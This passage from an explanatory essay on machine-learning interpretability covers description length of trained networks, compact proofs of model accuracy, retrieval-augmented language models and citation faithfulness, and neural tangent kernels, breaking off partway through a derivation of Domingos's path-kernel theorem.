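That feeling is not a reliable sign that people can predict a model. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the model had given its answer, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the short formula were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, but they did not follow the model more closely.

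### Were the examples the real causes?

None of these experiments directly tests the claim that KNN is understandable. To do that, researchers would have to give people the description of KNN, the stored data and a new input, and ask them to predict the output. The bird study used a real KNN model but asked people whether its answers were right. Hase and Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs, and prototypes determined those outputs, but a neural network measured the distances.

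In the other experiments with training images, the examples may have had little effect on the network's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen searched for similar images after the network had chosen a label. Yang and colleagues selected as helpful the examples that led a second, modified network to the same answer. Neither method shows that the original network would have answered differently without those images in its training data.

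Measuring an explanation's effect on people can't settle this either. One of the heatmaps in the 2021 study came from a separate program that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier. People who saw it judged everyday images almost as well as people who saw one of the genuine heatmaps (72.1% against 72.6%). False explanations seem to matter more when people have to predict the model's answers. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who learned about a classifier from heatmaps unrelated to its workings predicted its answers less accurately than people who had no explanation.

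## What makes a short description informative?

The code that trained a neural network is a short, exact description of where that network came from, and every trained network has one. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, the parameters that multiply its inputs. Nobody can explain how those weights turn a photograph into the answer "cat" except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. The training code is about as easy to state as k-nearest neighbours (KNN), but it is far less informative about how the model reaches its answers.

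### Why the weights may have no summary

Lillicrap and Kording think that people have so far needed a compact description to understand a system, and they doubt that a capable network's weights have one. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, or about 10^1600 if we count only 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices each, and nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position. They describe the rules of good Go play as "heavy tailed". Someone who learned only the few most important rules would still play far from perfectly, because the many lesser rules together matter so much.

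A large number of possible games is, by itself, weak evidence that good play is hard to describe briefly. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 1,000, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There are more than 10^260 ways to play, but the second player can always win by leaving a multiple of four counters after each of their turns. For Go, the better evidence is that people have long tried to distil it into instruction books, without much success.

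Lillicrap and Kording also argue that some knowledge can't be derived from general principles, so any system that uses it has to store it. For example, adults know that balloons can be rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 categories of object. They add that researchers had struggled to compress networks trained on ImageNet's photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and that people couldn't understand even the compressed networks.

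A gas has too many atoms to describe one by one, but its temperature and pressure are enough for accurate predictions. Lillicrap and Kording think this analogy misleads neuroscientists who hope for a similar summary of the brain. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects from as far back as the animal's birth. A network's weights are more like brain cells, since swapping two of them usually changes the outputs. Short laws can still describe a network's average behaviour, but they leave out the individual details, just as a gas's temperature doesn't give the position of any one atom.

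They conclude that neuroscientists should concentrate on how brains develop and learn. They don't claim that a compact description of a trained network is impossible, but they suggest a demanding standard for one, which is that it should let people write a program that plays Go or recognises images without any training.

A description of a KNN model with a billion stored facts would be informative even though the model wouldn't compress those facts either, because a reader could look up the facts behind each answer. The argument about balloons is therefore weaker than it seems. Incompressible facts are a bigger obstacle in a neural network, where training distributes them across weights that nobody can read.

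Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What does it mean to understand?*, object that understanding a network's code doesn't mean understanding the network, just as describing the brain with physics doesn't mean understanding the brain. Their best argument is that even if a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, people would still understand the code better than the network. They think this is because a programmer can trace how a mistake in the code affects everything else, while nobody can always do so for a mistake in a network's design.

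This overstates how well people understand code, since programmers' own mistakes often surprise them. But it is a good reason to doubt that compactness is what makes code clear. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, because Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that nobody they know understands how trained networks work.

### How many bits does a network need?

The standard theoretical measure of an object's description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object. A million zeros have very low complexity because a tiny program can print them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

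A trained network is also a string of bits, and its training run is a program that outputs that string. This puts an upper limit on its complexity:

bits for the network ≤ bits for the training code + bits for the data + bits for the random seed + a small constant

The seed is a number that determines all the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Anyone with the code, the data and the seed can repeat the run and get the same weights, as long as their computer does the arithmetic exactly the same way.

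The limit is most striking for a network that learns without human data, such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trained network takes up megabytes, but the rules of the game and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both simple to describe. A superhuman chess player can therefore have a very short description by Kolmogorov's measure.

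For language models, this limit is usually too loose to be useful. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 2 gigabytes. If it trained on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about four bytes each, its data would take up 80 gigabytes, so a list of its parameters would be much shorter than the data.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a shorter code by not trying to reproduce any particular training text. A "student" model generates a numbered series of candidate texts from a known seed, and a "teacher" model, which has usually trained on real data, chooses which ones the student learns from. The code records only the number of each chosen candidate. When the two models nearly agree, the teacher usually chooses one of the first candidates, so the number is short. Anyone who has the student's starting weights, the seed and the list of numbers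 can replay the student's training.

This code needs only about one bit per parameter for language models trained with the usual balance of model size and data. Among models with equal performance, the larger ones needed fewer bits, even as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues calculated these lengths without producing the codes, because searching for the right candidates would take far too long.

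This is strong evidence that a network is less complicated than its number of parameters suggests, but it doesn't make the network easier to understand. For a model with a billion parameters, the code would be roughly a billion bits recording choices among machine-written texts. Those bits are no more readable than the weights, and no one can use them without replaying the training.

### Short programs with outputs nobody can foresee

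Pseudorandom number generators, to which Gambhir and colleagues compared deep networks, are the extreme case. One common kind encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using its seed as the key. Anyone who has the seed can compute the thousandth output without computing the first 999. Cryptographers believe that, without the seed, no efficient method can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance.

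Finzi and colleagues prove a theorem about what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Among all the programs that run fast enough, they pick the one that minimizes the length of the program plus the length of the data encoded with its help. The program's length measures the structure the observer can find, which they call epiplexity. The encoded data's length measures what still looks random. A secure generator can be a program only a few lines long, yet its output looks almost entirely random to this observer. When it stretches a short seed into n bits, the random part is more than n − 2 − nε bits, where ε is a tiny allowance for imperfections in the generator. The epiplexity is little more than a constant, however large n becomes.

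Knowing the seed removes the uncertainty, but the outputs still form no pattern that a person could use. Each must be computed separately, and changing one digit of the seed scrambles them all. With KNN, a small change to the input often leaves the neighbours unchanged, so one answer is a good guide to the answers for nearby inputs. An informative description has to determine the outputs and also let a reader use one case to work out another.

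Another problem with training code is that it takes so long to run. Finzi and colleagues use the standard estimate that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, while running the finished model takes about 2N operations per token. For the model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10^20 operations to train it and 2 × 10^9 to process one token. Someone with only the code and the data therefore needs about 60 billion times as much computation to get the first token as someone with the weights.

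An object's "logical depth", a term from the physicist Charles Bennett, is roughly the time needed to produce it from its shortest program, or from one almost as short. The output of a pseudorandom generator is shallow because a short program produces it quickly. A trained network is probably deep, though nobody has ruled out an equally short program that produces the same weights faster. KNN avoids a long training computation because its training only stores the data.

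### Five tests for a description

A neural network's learning rule and prediction rule both have short descriptions. The table compares them with the sentence about KNN for a reader who also has whatever each description refers to, such as the stored examples, the training data and seed, or the weights.

| Test | KNN | Network's learning rule | Network's prediction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it predict single outputs? | Yes | Only after training | Yes, by full calculation |
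| Is it cheap to apply? | Yes, after one search | No | For a computer |
| Are its ingredients legible? | Yes, if the features are | Yes | No |
| Does it stay right when the data change? | Yes, immediately | Yes, after retraining | Only with new weights |
| Does it rule out other algorithms? | Yes | No | No |

KNN takes a person less effort to work through than a neural network because the person can often see that most of the stored points don't matter, as in the earlier example with five points on a line. Nobody knows a general way to ignore most of a network's weights so easily. KNN doesn't save computing power, though, since comparing an input with a billion stored points takes a computer at least as much work as running a network with a billion parameters.

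The last test excludes descriptions as broad as Shen's "finds parameters which satisfy certain constraints". It also excludes a network's prediction rule, because networks that follow the same rule can solve the same problem in different ways.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) discusses small networks that add whole numbers and start again from zero after 58, as a clock starts again after 12. Earlier researchers had found two algorithms in such networks. Both place each number at a point on a circle, so that adding the numbers means adding their angles. The "clock" algorithm does this by multiplying the coordinates of the two points. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point whose angle is halfway between theirs, and then doubles that angle.

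Knowing which algorithm a network uses helps predict its mistakes. When two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction, so the pizza algorithm fails unless something else in the network compensates. The clock algorithm doesn't have this weakness. A detail of the network's design can affect which algorithm it learns, and someone who knew only that gradient descent had reduced the loss couldn't tell which to expect.

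KNN does well on these tests largely because its learning rule and its prediction rule both use the training examples directly. Training stores the examples and prediction looks them up, so a reader can trace how a change in the data changes an answer. A network's two rules are connected only by its weights. Networks still lack a description that starts from something people can read, such as training examples or recognisable features, and lets them work out particular outputs without repeating the training or all the arithmetic.

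### The explanation has to be short, and not only the code

The source code for k-nearest neighbors (KNN) is the same whether its labels form two neat groups or alternate at random, but even KNN has no short summary when they alternate at random. So the length of the code can't be the right measure of how well anyone can understand the model.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the length of the explanation instead. One could prove a model's accuracy by running it on every possible input and counting the correct answers. The program for this is only a few lines long, but they measure the proof by the record of every step the program performs, which would be enormous. On this view, understanding a model means being able to establish what it does with much less work than running it on every input, so the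 length of an explanation should be compared with that work rather than with the number of weights or lines of code.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Each was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers examined the weights and found that the models gave more "attention" to larger numbers, then copied the numbers they attended to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. For the numbers 5, 12, 20 and 21, this gives 21 about 77% of the attention and 20 nearly all the rest, so the model outputs 21.

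They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this algorithm to different degrees. Each strategy produced a guaranteed minimum accuracy for every model. The table shows the averages for three of the strategies, with the number of operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
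| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the calculation using the algorithm | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second strategy works because if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must be right on the original input too. Checking the simpler inputs takes about four million times less work than checking everything, and the guarantee is less than five points lower.

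To measure understanding, Gross and colleagues estimated how many free numbers each proof left unexplained. Running every input left about a billion, the second strategy about 16,000, and the third about 8,000. Shorter proofs went with more understanding, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the relationship comes from the large gaps between these three kinds of proof, and because the researchers had designed the shorter ones around what they already understood.

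Some proofs replaced part of the model with a simplified version. Their guarantees tended to be higher for models whose weights matched the simplification better, even though those proofs were not longer. A proof of this kind can therefore help show whether an explanation is true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. Surprise accounting, a related proposal, adds the length of an explanation to the surprise that remains once someone has it.

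The guarantees also show how much a short explanation can leave out. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a good account of these models, but the proof strategy that relied on it most guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy for models that were almost always right. The weights contain small irregularities, and a proof must allow for the worst way these could combine unless someone can explain why that doesn't happen. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the calculation separately, the possible errors multiplied until the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why such errors stay small.

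Someone who only wants to know how a network can do its task at all may not care about those irregularities. A person can learn how a pendulum clock keeps time without measuring every gear. But for a large language model, even such a rough description may not exist, because the model's abilities might depend on a vast number of separate rules of thumb. This would extend Lillicrap and Kording's view of Go to language.

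Later researchers have used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how such networks work, but Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every input. Their checking program never overstates a network's accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation leads to a low guarantee.

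Yip and colleagues did something similar for the pizza algorithm. Earlier researchers had tried every input to confirm that the network's middle layer doubled the angle. Yip and colleagues count that kind of check as "zero understanding" of how the layer works. They found that each unit in the layer computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate the total area, which gives the doubled angle. This let them put a limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

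People wrote all of these proofs by hand, for tiny networks that do simple mathematical tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to express the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gives useful guarantees for some individual layers, but the errors add up across the whole model until the guarantee is useless.

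## Does a language model become understandable when it looks up its knowledge?

Looking up knowledge makes a language model only partly understandable. A retrieval-augmented model looks up stored text when it answers, and people can see what text it found. In some designs, they can also work out how the answer would change without that text. But a neural network usually determines which text counts as similar, and in most designs a network also determines how the text affects the answer.

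### Predicting a word from similar contexts

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added k-nearest neighbours (KNN) to this step and called the result kNN-LM. It works like this:

1. Run a trained language model over a large collection of text. At every position, store the model's internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text so far, along with the word that came next.
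2. When predicting a new word, compute the internal state for the current text in the same way.
3. Find the stored states closest to it.
4. Let each of these neighbours vote for the word that followed it. A neighbour at squared distance d gets a vote of e^(−d), so closer neighbours count for more.
5. Divide the votes by their total to get probabilities, and mix these with the network's own prediction.

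The formula for the mixture is:

probability of a word = λ × neighbours' probability + (1 − λ) × network's probability

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the neighbours count. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the store holds only three entries (all the numbers are invented):

| Stored context | Next word | Squared distance | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
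| Australia's capital city is | Canberra | 1 | 66.5% |
| The largest city in Australia is | Sydney | 2 | 24.5% |
| Parliament House is in | Canberra | 3 | 9.0% |

The neighbours give Canberra 75.5% and Sydney 24.5%. The network alone gives Canberra 40% and Sydney 50%, so it would get the answer wrong. With λ = 0.25, Canberra gets 0.25 × 75.5 + 0.75 × 40 = 48.9% and Sydney gets 43.6%, so the neighbours correct the mistake. Deleting the first entry would lower Canberra to 36.7% and raise Sydney to 55.8%, making the answer wrong again.

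Anyone who has the distances and the network's prediction can do this calculation, just as they could with ordinary KNN. But with λ = 0.25, the neighbours can't change any word's probability by more than 25 percentage points. And as *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out, they raise the correct word's probability only when they give it a higher probability than the network does.

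*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) notes that an ordinary language model also compares its internal state with stored lists of numbers in its last step, using one list for each word in its vocabulary. Those lists are parameters that nobody can read, whereas each stored state in kNN-LM comes from a particular passage that a person can look up.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between. Lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, neighbours reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the neighbours came from articles the network had trained on. In another test, a network trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59. Giving it a store of about 3 billion tokens reduced this to 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a network trained on all 3 billion.

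Most of this improvement depended on the network's measure of similarity. When Khandelwal and colleagues instead combined the network with a simple model that matches exact sequences of words, perplexity improved by only about 0.2. Storing one of the network's internal states gave a perplexity of 16.06 on their validation data and storing another gave 17.07, although the short description of kNN-LM fits both versions.

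There are also many neighbours. Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved 1,024 for each token, so a 200-token answer would come with more than 200,000. Sometimes one neighbour has nearly all the weight, which makes the explanation much shorter.

### Why similar contexts don't help with reasoning

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added nearest-neighbour lookup to three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their larger store held 610 million tokens, mostly from news and Wikipedia. It improved all three models' perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the models often did slightly better on simple tasks such as judging whether a review was positive.

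The models usually did slightly worse with neighbours on questions that required reasoning. Llama 2's score fell from 14.8% to 12.1% on school maths problems and from 41.8% to 38.3% on difficult science questions. Many of the other differences were smaller than one percentage point.

The neighbours made some of the mistakes easy to explain. A model correctly named Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK without them, but answered Asda with them, because a stored news article had "Asda" after the words "Supermarket giant". When the question was how many instruments were in a list of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, the neighbours changed the answer from 11 to 10. One of them was a passage in which 10 was the time needed to complete a route.

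They could also reveal that a correct answer depended on irrelevant text. Llama 2 correctly labelled one review as positive only after it retrieved positive words from passages in maths textbooks.

Better search would help but wouldn't be enough. When Geng and colleagues ensured that the correct answer was always among the neighbours, accuracy on a set of real users' questions rose from 24% to 46%. It may not have risen further partly because they gave neighbours at most 30% of the weight. A more basic problem is that neighbours can only add probability to words that have followed similar text. Counting instruments requires combining several facts, and the total may not follow any similar text in the store.

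### Letting the network read the text

A network that reads whole passages can combine what they contain. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) built such a model, RETRO, in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. RETRO divides its text into chunks of 64 tokens, and a separate network called BERT turns each chunk into a list of numbers. A search then finds the stored chunks with the closest lists and returns each one with the 64 tokens that followed it in its source.

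A small network encodes these passages. As the main network predicts the next chunk, it uses attention to draw on the encoded passages, giving some parts more weight than others. The passages can also affect later chunks indirectly, because the network reuses its internal states from earlier text.

RETRO had 25 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, but with a database of nearly two trillion tokens it performed about as well on a broad collection of text. Its performance kept improving as the database grew.

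RETRO doesn't combine retrieved passages by a vote that a reader could count. When Borgeaud and colleagues switched off the database, RETRO did only slightly worse than an ordinary network, so its parameters probably hold much of the same knowledge. Finding the answer in a retrieved passage therefore doesn't prove that RETRO got it from there.

The simplest design puts the retrieved text in the prompt and needs no special network. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) used a typical version. For each question, a search program found five passages of about 100 tokens. The prompt contained these passages and instructions to answer using only them, to end every sentence with the number of one passage as a citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer.

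The search program used BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question. People can check that calculation, so they can understand how the program measures similarity. But the network still reads the passages and writes the answer, and its workings are as hard to follow as before.

| | kNN-LM | RETRO | Retrieval in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it retrieve? | Words that followed similar text | Passages of 128 tokens | Passages or documents |
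| What measures similarity? | The language model itself | BERT, a separate network | Any search method |
| How does the text affect the answer? | By a weighted vote | Through the network | Through the network |
| How can we find the effect of deleting an entry? | By arithmetic, given the distances | By running the model again | By running the model again |

### What happens when someone deletes a fact?

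Deleting text from a model's external database won't remove a fact that the network has also memorized. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this memorization by training small language models to look up specific facts in a database instead.

First, another model marked facts in Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth. It recorded each as a subject, a relation and a value, which produced 54.6 million entries. The training loss ignored the values, so training didn't directly reward the language model for memorizing them. When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a query containing the subject and the relation, receives the value of the closest match, and continues writing. This is much like KNN with k = 1, and people can read both the query and the stored fact.

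Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on a set of 200 invented authors by removing the entries for 5% of them. A statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about the removed authors from those of a model never trained on them. The edited model's performance on other questions did not fall.

Raeesi and Roed (2026) examined deletion more closely in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. In 12,228 trials, they deleted a fact and any versions of it under other names, then asked the model about it with the database on and off. They used part of the original database and 12 small ones of their own, some filled with entries designed to cause trouble.

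On the original database, the model answered correctly about 46% of the time before deletion and about 1% afterwards. On the most troublesome databases, accuracy fell only from about 33% to 14%. For example, one deleted entry gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. In one database, another entry still listed Washington, D.C. as the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States", and the model used it to give the deleted answer. In a different database, the model retrieved the largest city instead and answered New York City.

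Anyone who understands KNN could have expected both results. The system returned the closest remaining entry, however poor the match, so deleting one neighbour let another take its place. The short description was correct, but predicting a particular answer from it required knowing which entry was next closest.

With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of trials. Raeesi and Roed conclude that its parameters held almost none of these facts. That conclusion may be too strong, because the lookup returned "unknown" and the model may have followed that result even when its parameters held the answer. A model that Zhao and colleagues tested completed 38.5% of a set of factual statements correctly without its database, compared with 58.1% with it. Some of the correct answers without the database may have been good guesses, but the parameters probably held some facts too.

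*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, replaces the written query with the model's internal state. The stored facts are still readable, and each one is linked to its source. A model with 360 million parameters and about 240 million stored facts answered 21.7% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When it could not look anything up, it answered 0.5% correctly.

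Another version wrote each query as a question in plain English, and it answered only 7.5% correctly. In this experiment, making the queries readable cut the model's correct answers by about two-thirds.

Unreadable queries make the model's mistakes harder to explain. When Feldman and colleagues asked who had directed a film called *The Photo*, the lookup returned the name of a cinematographer and then details of a photography magazine. A reader can see that these are the wrong facts, but can't read the query to see what the model was searching for.

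These experiments deleted facts but didn't replace them. The best evidence about editing comes from 100 sampled questions about obscure subjects. Feldman and colleagues' model got 45 of them wrong. In 32 of those cases it retrieved the wrong fact, in 12 it never looked up the right kind of fact, and in only one did it retrieve the right fact and fail to use it. Editing an entry would therefore probably change the answer as expected, provided that the model looked up that entry.

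### Did the cited passage produce the answer?

A language model that answers from passages in its prompt writes its citations as part of its output, and a passage it cites may have had no effect on the answer. Citations are therefore a different kind of evidence from the neighbours in KNN, which determine the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped to cause the statement. A model might answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cite whichever passage agrees. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, and a reader could not detect this by checking the source.

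They tested for this with Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents. After the model answered a question, they copied a short phrase from the answer into another document and asked again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document came from an unrelated search, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

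Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared each result with a run in which they added nothing. The comparison casts doubt on the 55%, because a model often cites the same document again no matter what they add to it. The 57% doesn't have that problem, but it comes from a different model and leaves out answers in which the phrase didn't reappear.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

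Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set about other web pages. Three models that other researchers had trained from Qwen with rewards for correct answers were no better, and one was slightly worse on the web pages, at 5.9%. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement.

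Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the changed cartoon summary does contain part of the answer. They didn't check individual cases to see how often this happened. The experiment is good evidence that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show which passage, if any, produced the original answer.

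A more direct test would be to change the relevant fact in the cited passage. Wallat and colleagues argue that if the citation is faithful, the model should then either change its answer or get the old one from somewhere else, such as another passage or its own memory. Neither team ran this test. If the answer stayed the same, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might have used a second copy of the fact. Deleting one of two identical neighbours in KNN changes nothing for the same reason, but there we could find the second copy in the stored data. A language model's second copy might be in its parameters, where nobody knows how to look it up.

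## Is a trained neural network a kernel machine that compares inputs with its training data?

A trained neural network is a kernel machine in one idealised case, when its layers are infinitely wide and scaled in the right way. Its output is then a sum of the input's similarities to each training example, weighted by fixed coefficients. Ordinary networks follow a similar-looking formula, but applying it requires a record of the whole of training, so it is much less useful for understanding the network.

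### From votes to weighted sums

K-nearest neighbours (KNN) gives each of the k closest examples one vote and ignores the rest. A kernel machine lets every training example count, in proportion to its similarity to the input:

output = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Here x is the input and x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples. The kernel function K measures how similar two inputs are. Training sets the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on, and the constant b. kNN-LM works in a similar way, because it gives nearer neighbours more weight.

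The earlier model with five points on a line shows the difference. Suppose each A has a coefficient of +1 and each B has −1, b is zero, and the kernel is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two points. A positive total means A. For the input 2.9:

| Stored point | Label | Similarity to 2.9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0.445 | +0.445 |
| 4 | B | 0.298 | −0.298 |
| 1 | A | 0.027 | +0.027 |
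| 5 | B | 0.012 | −0.012 |
| 9 | B | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The total is 0.162, so the answer is A. Deleting the point at 1 changed the answer of the KNN model with k = 3, but here it only lowers the total to 0.135. Deleting the point at 2 makes the total negative and changes the answer to B.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict definition of a kernel machine. The kernel must give two inputs the same score in either order. It must also be "positive semi-definite", which in practice means that each input can be turned into a list of numbers so that the score is the dot product of the two lists (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Finally, the coefficients and the constant must be the same for every input, so a new input changes only the similarities and a reader can reuse the coefficients.

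### Measuring similarity with gradients

Training gives a neural network a kernel, even though none is written into it. For a given input, the output's gradient lists how much a small change to each parameter would change the output. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. It is large when the same changes to the parameters would move both outputs in the same direction.

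In the fuel-economy formula, raising the constant by 1 raises every prediction by 1, and raising the slope by 1 raises a prediction by the car's weight in thousands of pounds. The gradient is therefore (1, 3) for a 3,000-pound car and (1, 4) for a 4,000-pound car. The kernel between the two cars is 1 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, and the kernel of the lighter car with itself is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10.

A small training step on one example changes the output for another input in proportion to the kernel between them. In the earlier example, one step of gradient descent on the lighter car raised the slope to 1.2 and the constant to 0.4. This raised the prediction for that car from 0 to 4 and the prediction for the heavier car from 0 to 5.2, although training never used the heavier car. The two increases are in the ratio 10 to 13, the same as the kernels.

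The kernel for the fuel formula never changes because the gradients don't depend on the current values of the parameters. A neural network's gradients do depend on them, so its kernel starts out random, like its parameters, and changes as the network trains.

### Why an infinitely wide network keeps the same kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a function that is the same for every random start and doesn't change during training.

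The argument is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of n units, whose outputs are added up and divided by √n. The division makes each parameter's effect on the network's output about 1/√n in size. To compare two inputs, the kernel multiplies each parameter's effect on the output for one input by its effect for the other, then adds the products. This gives about n terms of size 1/n, so the kernel is an average over the units. With enough randomly initialized units, that average is almost the same for every initialization.

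The parameters also barely need to move. If each of n parameters shifts by about 1/√n, and each shift changes the output by 1/√n times that amount, the total change is n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With a million parameters, each shift is only about 0.001. The gradients hardly change, so the kernel hardly changes either. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives a physicist's version of this argument. Jacot and colleagues add that the lower layers still learn, because many tiny changes together have a large effect.

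The scaling is essential. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) notes that under the scaling people typically use in practice, the initial kernel grows without limit as the network gets wider.

Once the kernel is fixed, training on squared error amounts to kernel regression, a standard method that chooses the coefficients so that the weighted sum reproduces every training label. Suppose there are two training examples with labels 3 and 0, each has a kernel of 1 with itself, and their kernel with each other is 0.5. The network's output starts at zero everywhere. The coefficients must satisfy:

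a₁ + 0.5a₂ = 3
0.5a₁ + a₂ = 0

The solution is a₁ = 4 and a₂ = −2. For a new input with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the two examples, the fully trained network outputs 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 2.6. We can also calculate, without training a network, that deleting the example labelled 0 would change the remaining coefficient to 3 and the output to 2.4.

This comes close to the kind of description that makes KNN understandable, and the similarity measure is also short. Jacot and colleagues compute it with a few lines of mathematics, repeated for each layer. The formula depends only on the number of layers, the nonlinear function and the spread of the starting parameters. For the plain networks they studied, the similarity of two inputs then depends only on their lengths and the angle between them.

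A kernel machine is still harder to use than KNN. Every example can affect every answer, so a reader can't ignore the distant ones. Deleting one example also changes the coefficients of the others, and a million examples have a trillion pairwise similarities.

The result was also harder to extend to classification. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct label. The outputs can therefore grow without limit, moving the parameters far from their starting values. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) that the kernel stays nearly constant in wide networks if training either penalises movement away from those starting values or uses labels that give every class some probability, such as 98% "cat" and 1% each for "dog" and "horse".

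### Domingos's theorem

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels generally change during training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, accounted for this by adding up the tangent kernel over all of training to get the path kernel.

The proof needs only calculus. Let y be the model's output for any input x, let yᵢ be its output for training example i, and let wⱼ be its parameters. Let eᵢ be the rate at which the loss falls as yᵢ rises. If the loss is half the squared error, eᵢ is the correct label minus yᵢ.

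1. If the training steps are tiny, each parameter moves steadily in the direction that reduces the loss L:
   dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ

2. The parameters affect the loss only through the outputs for the training examples, so this movement is a sum over those examples:
   dwⱼ/dt = Σᵢ eᵢ × ∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ

3. As the parameters move, so does the output for x:
   dy/dt = Σⱼ ∂y/∂wⱼ × dwⱼ/dt

4. Put the expression from step 2 into step 3 and group the terms by training example:
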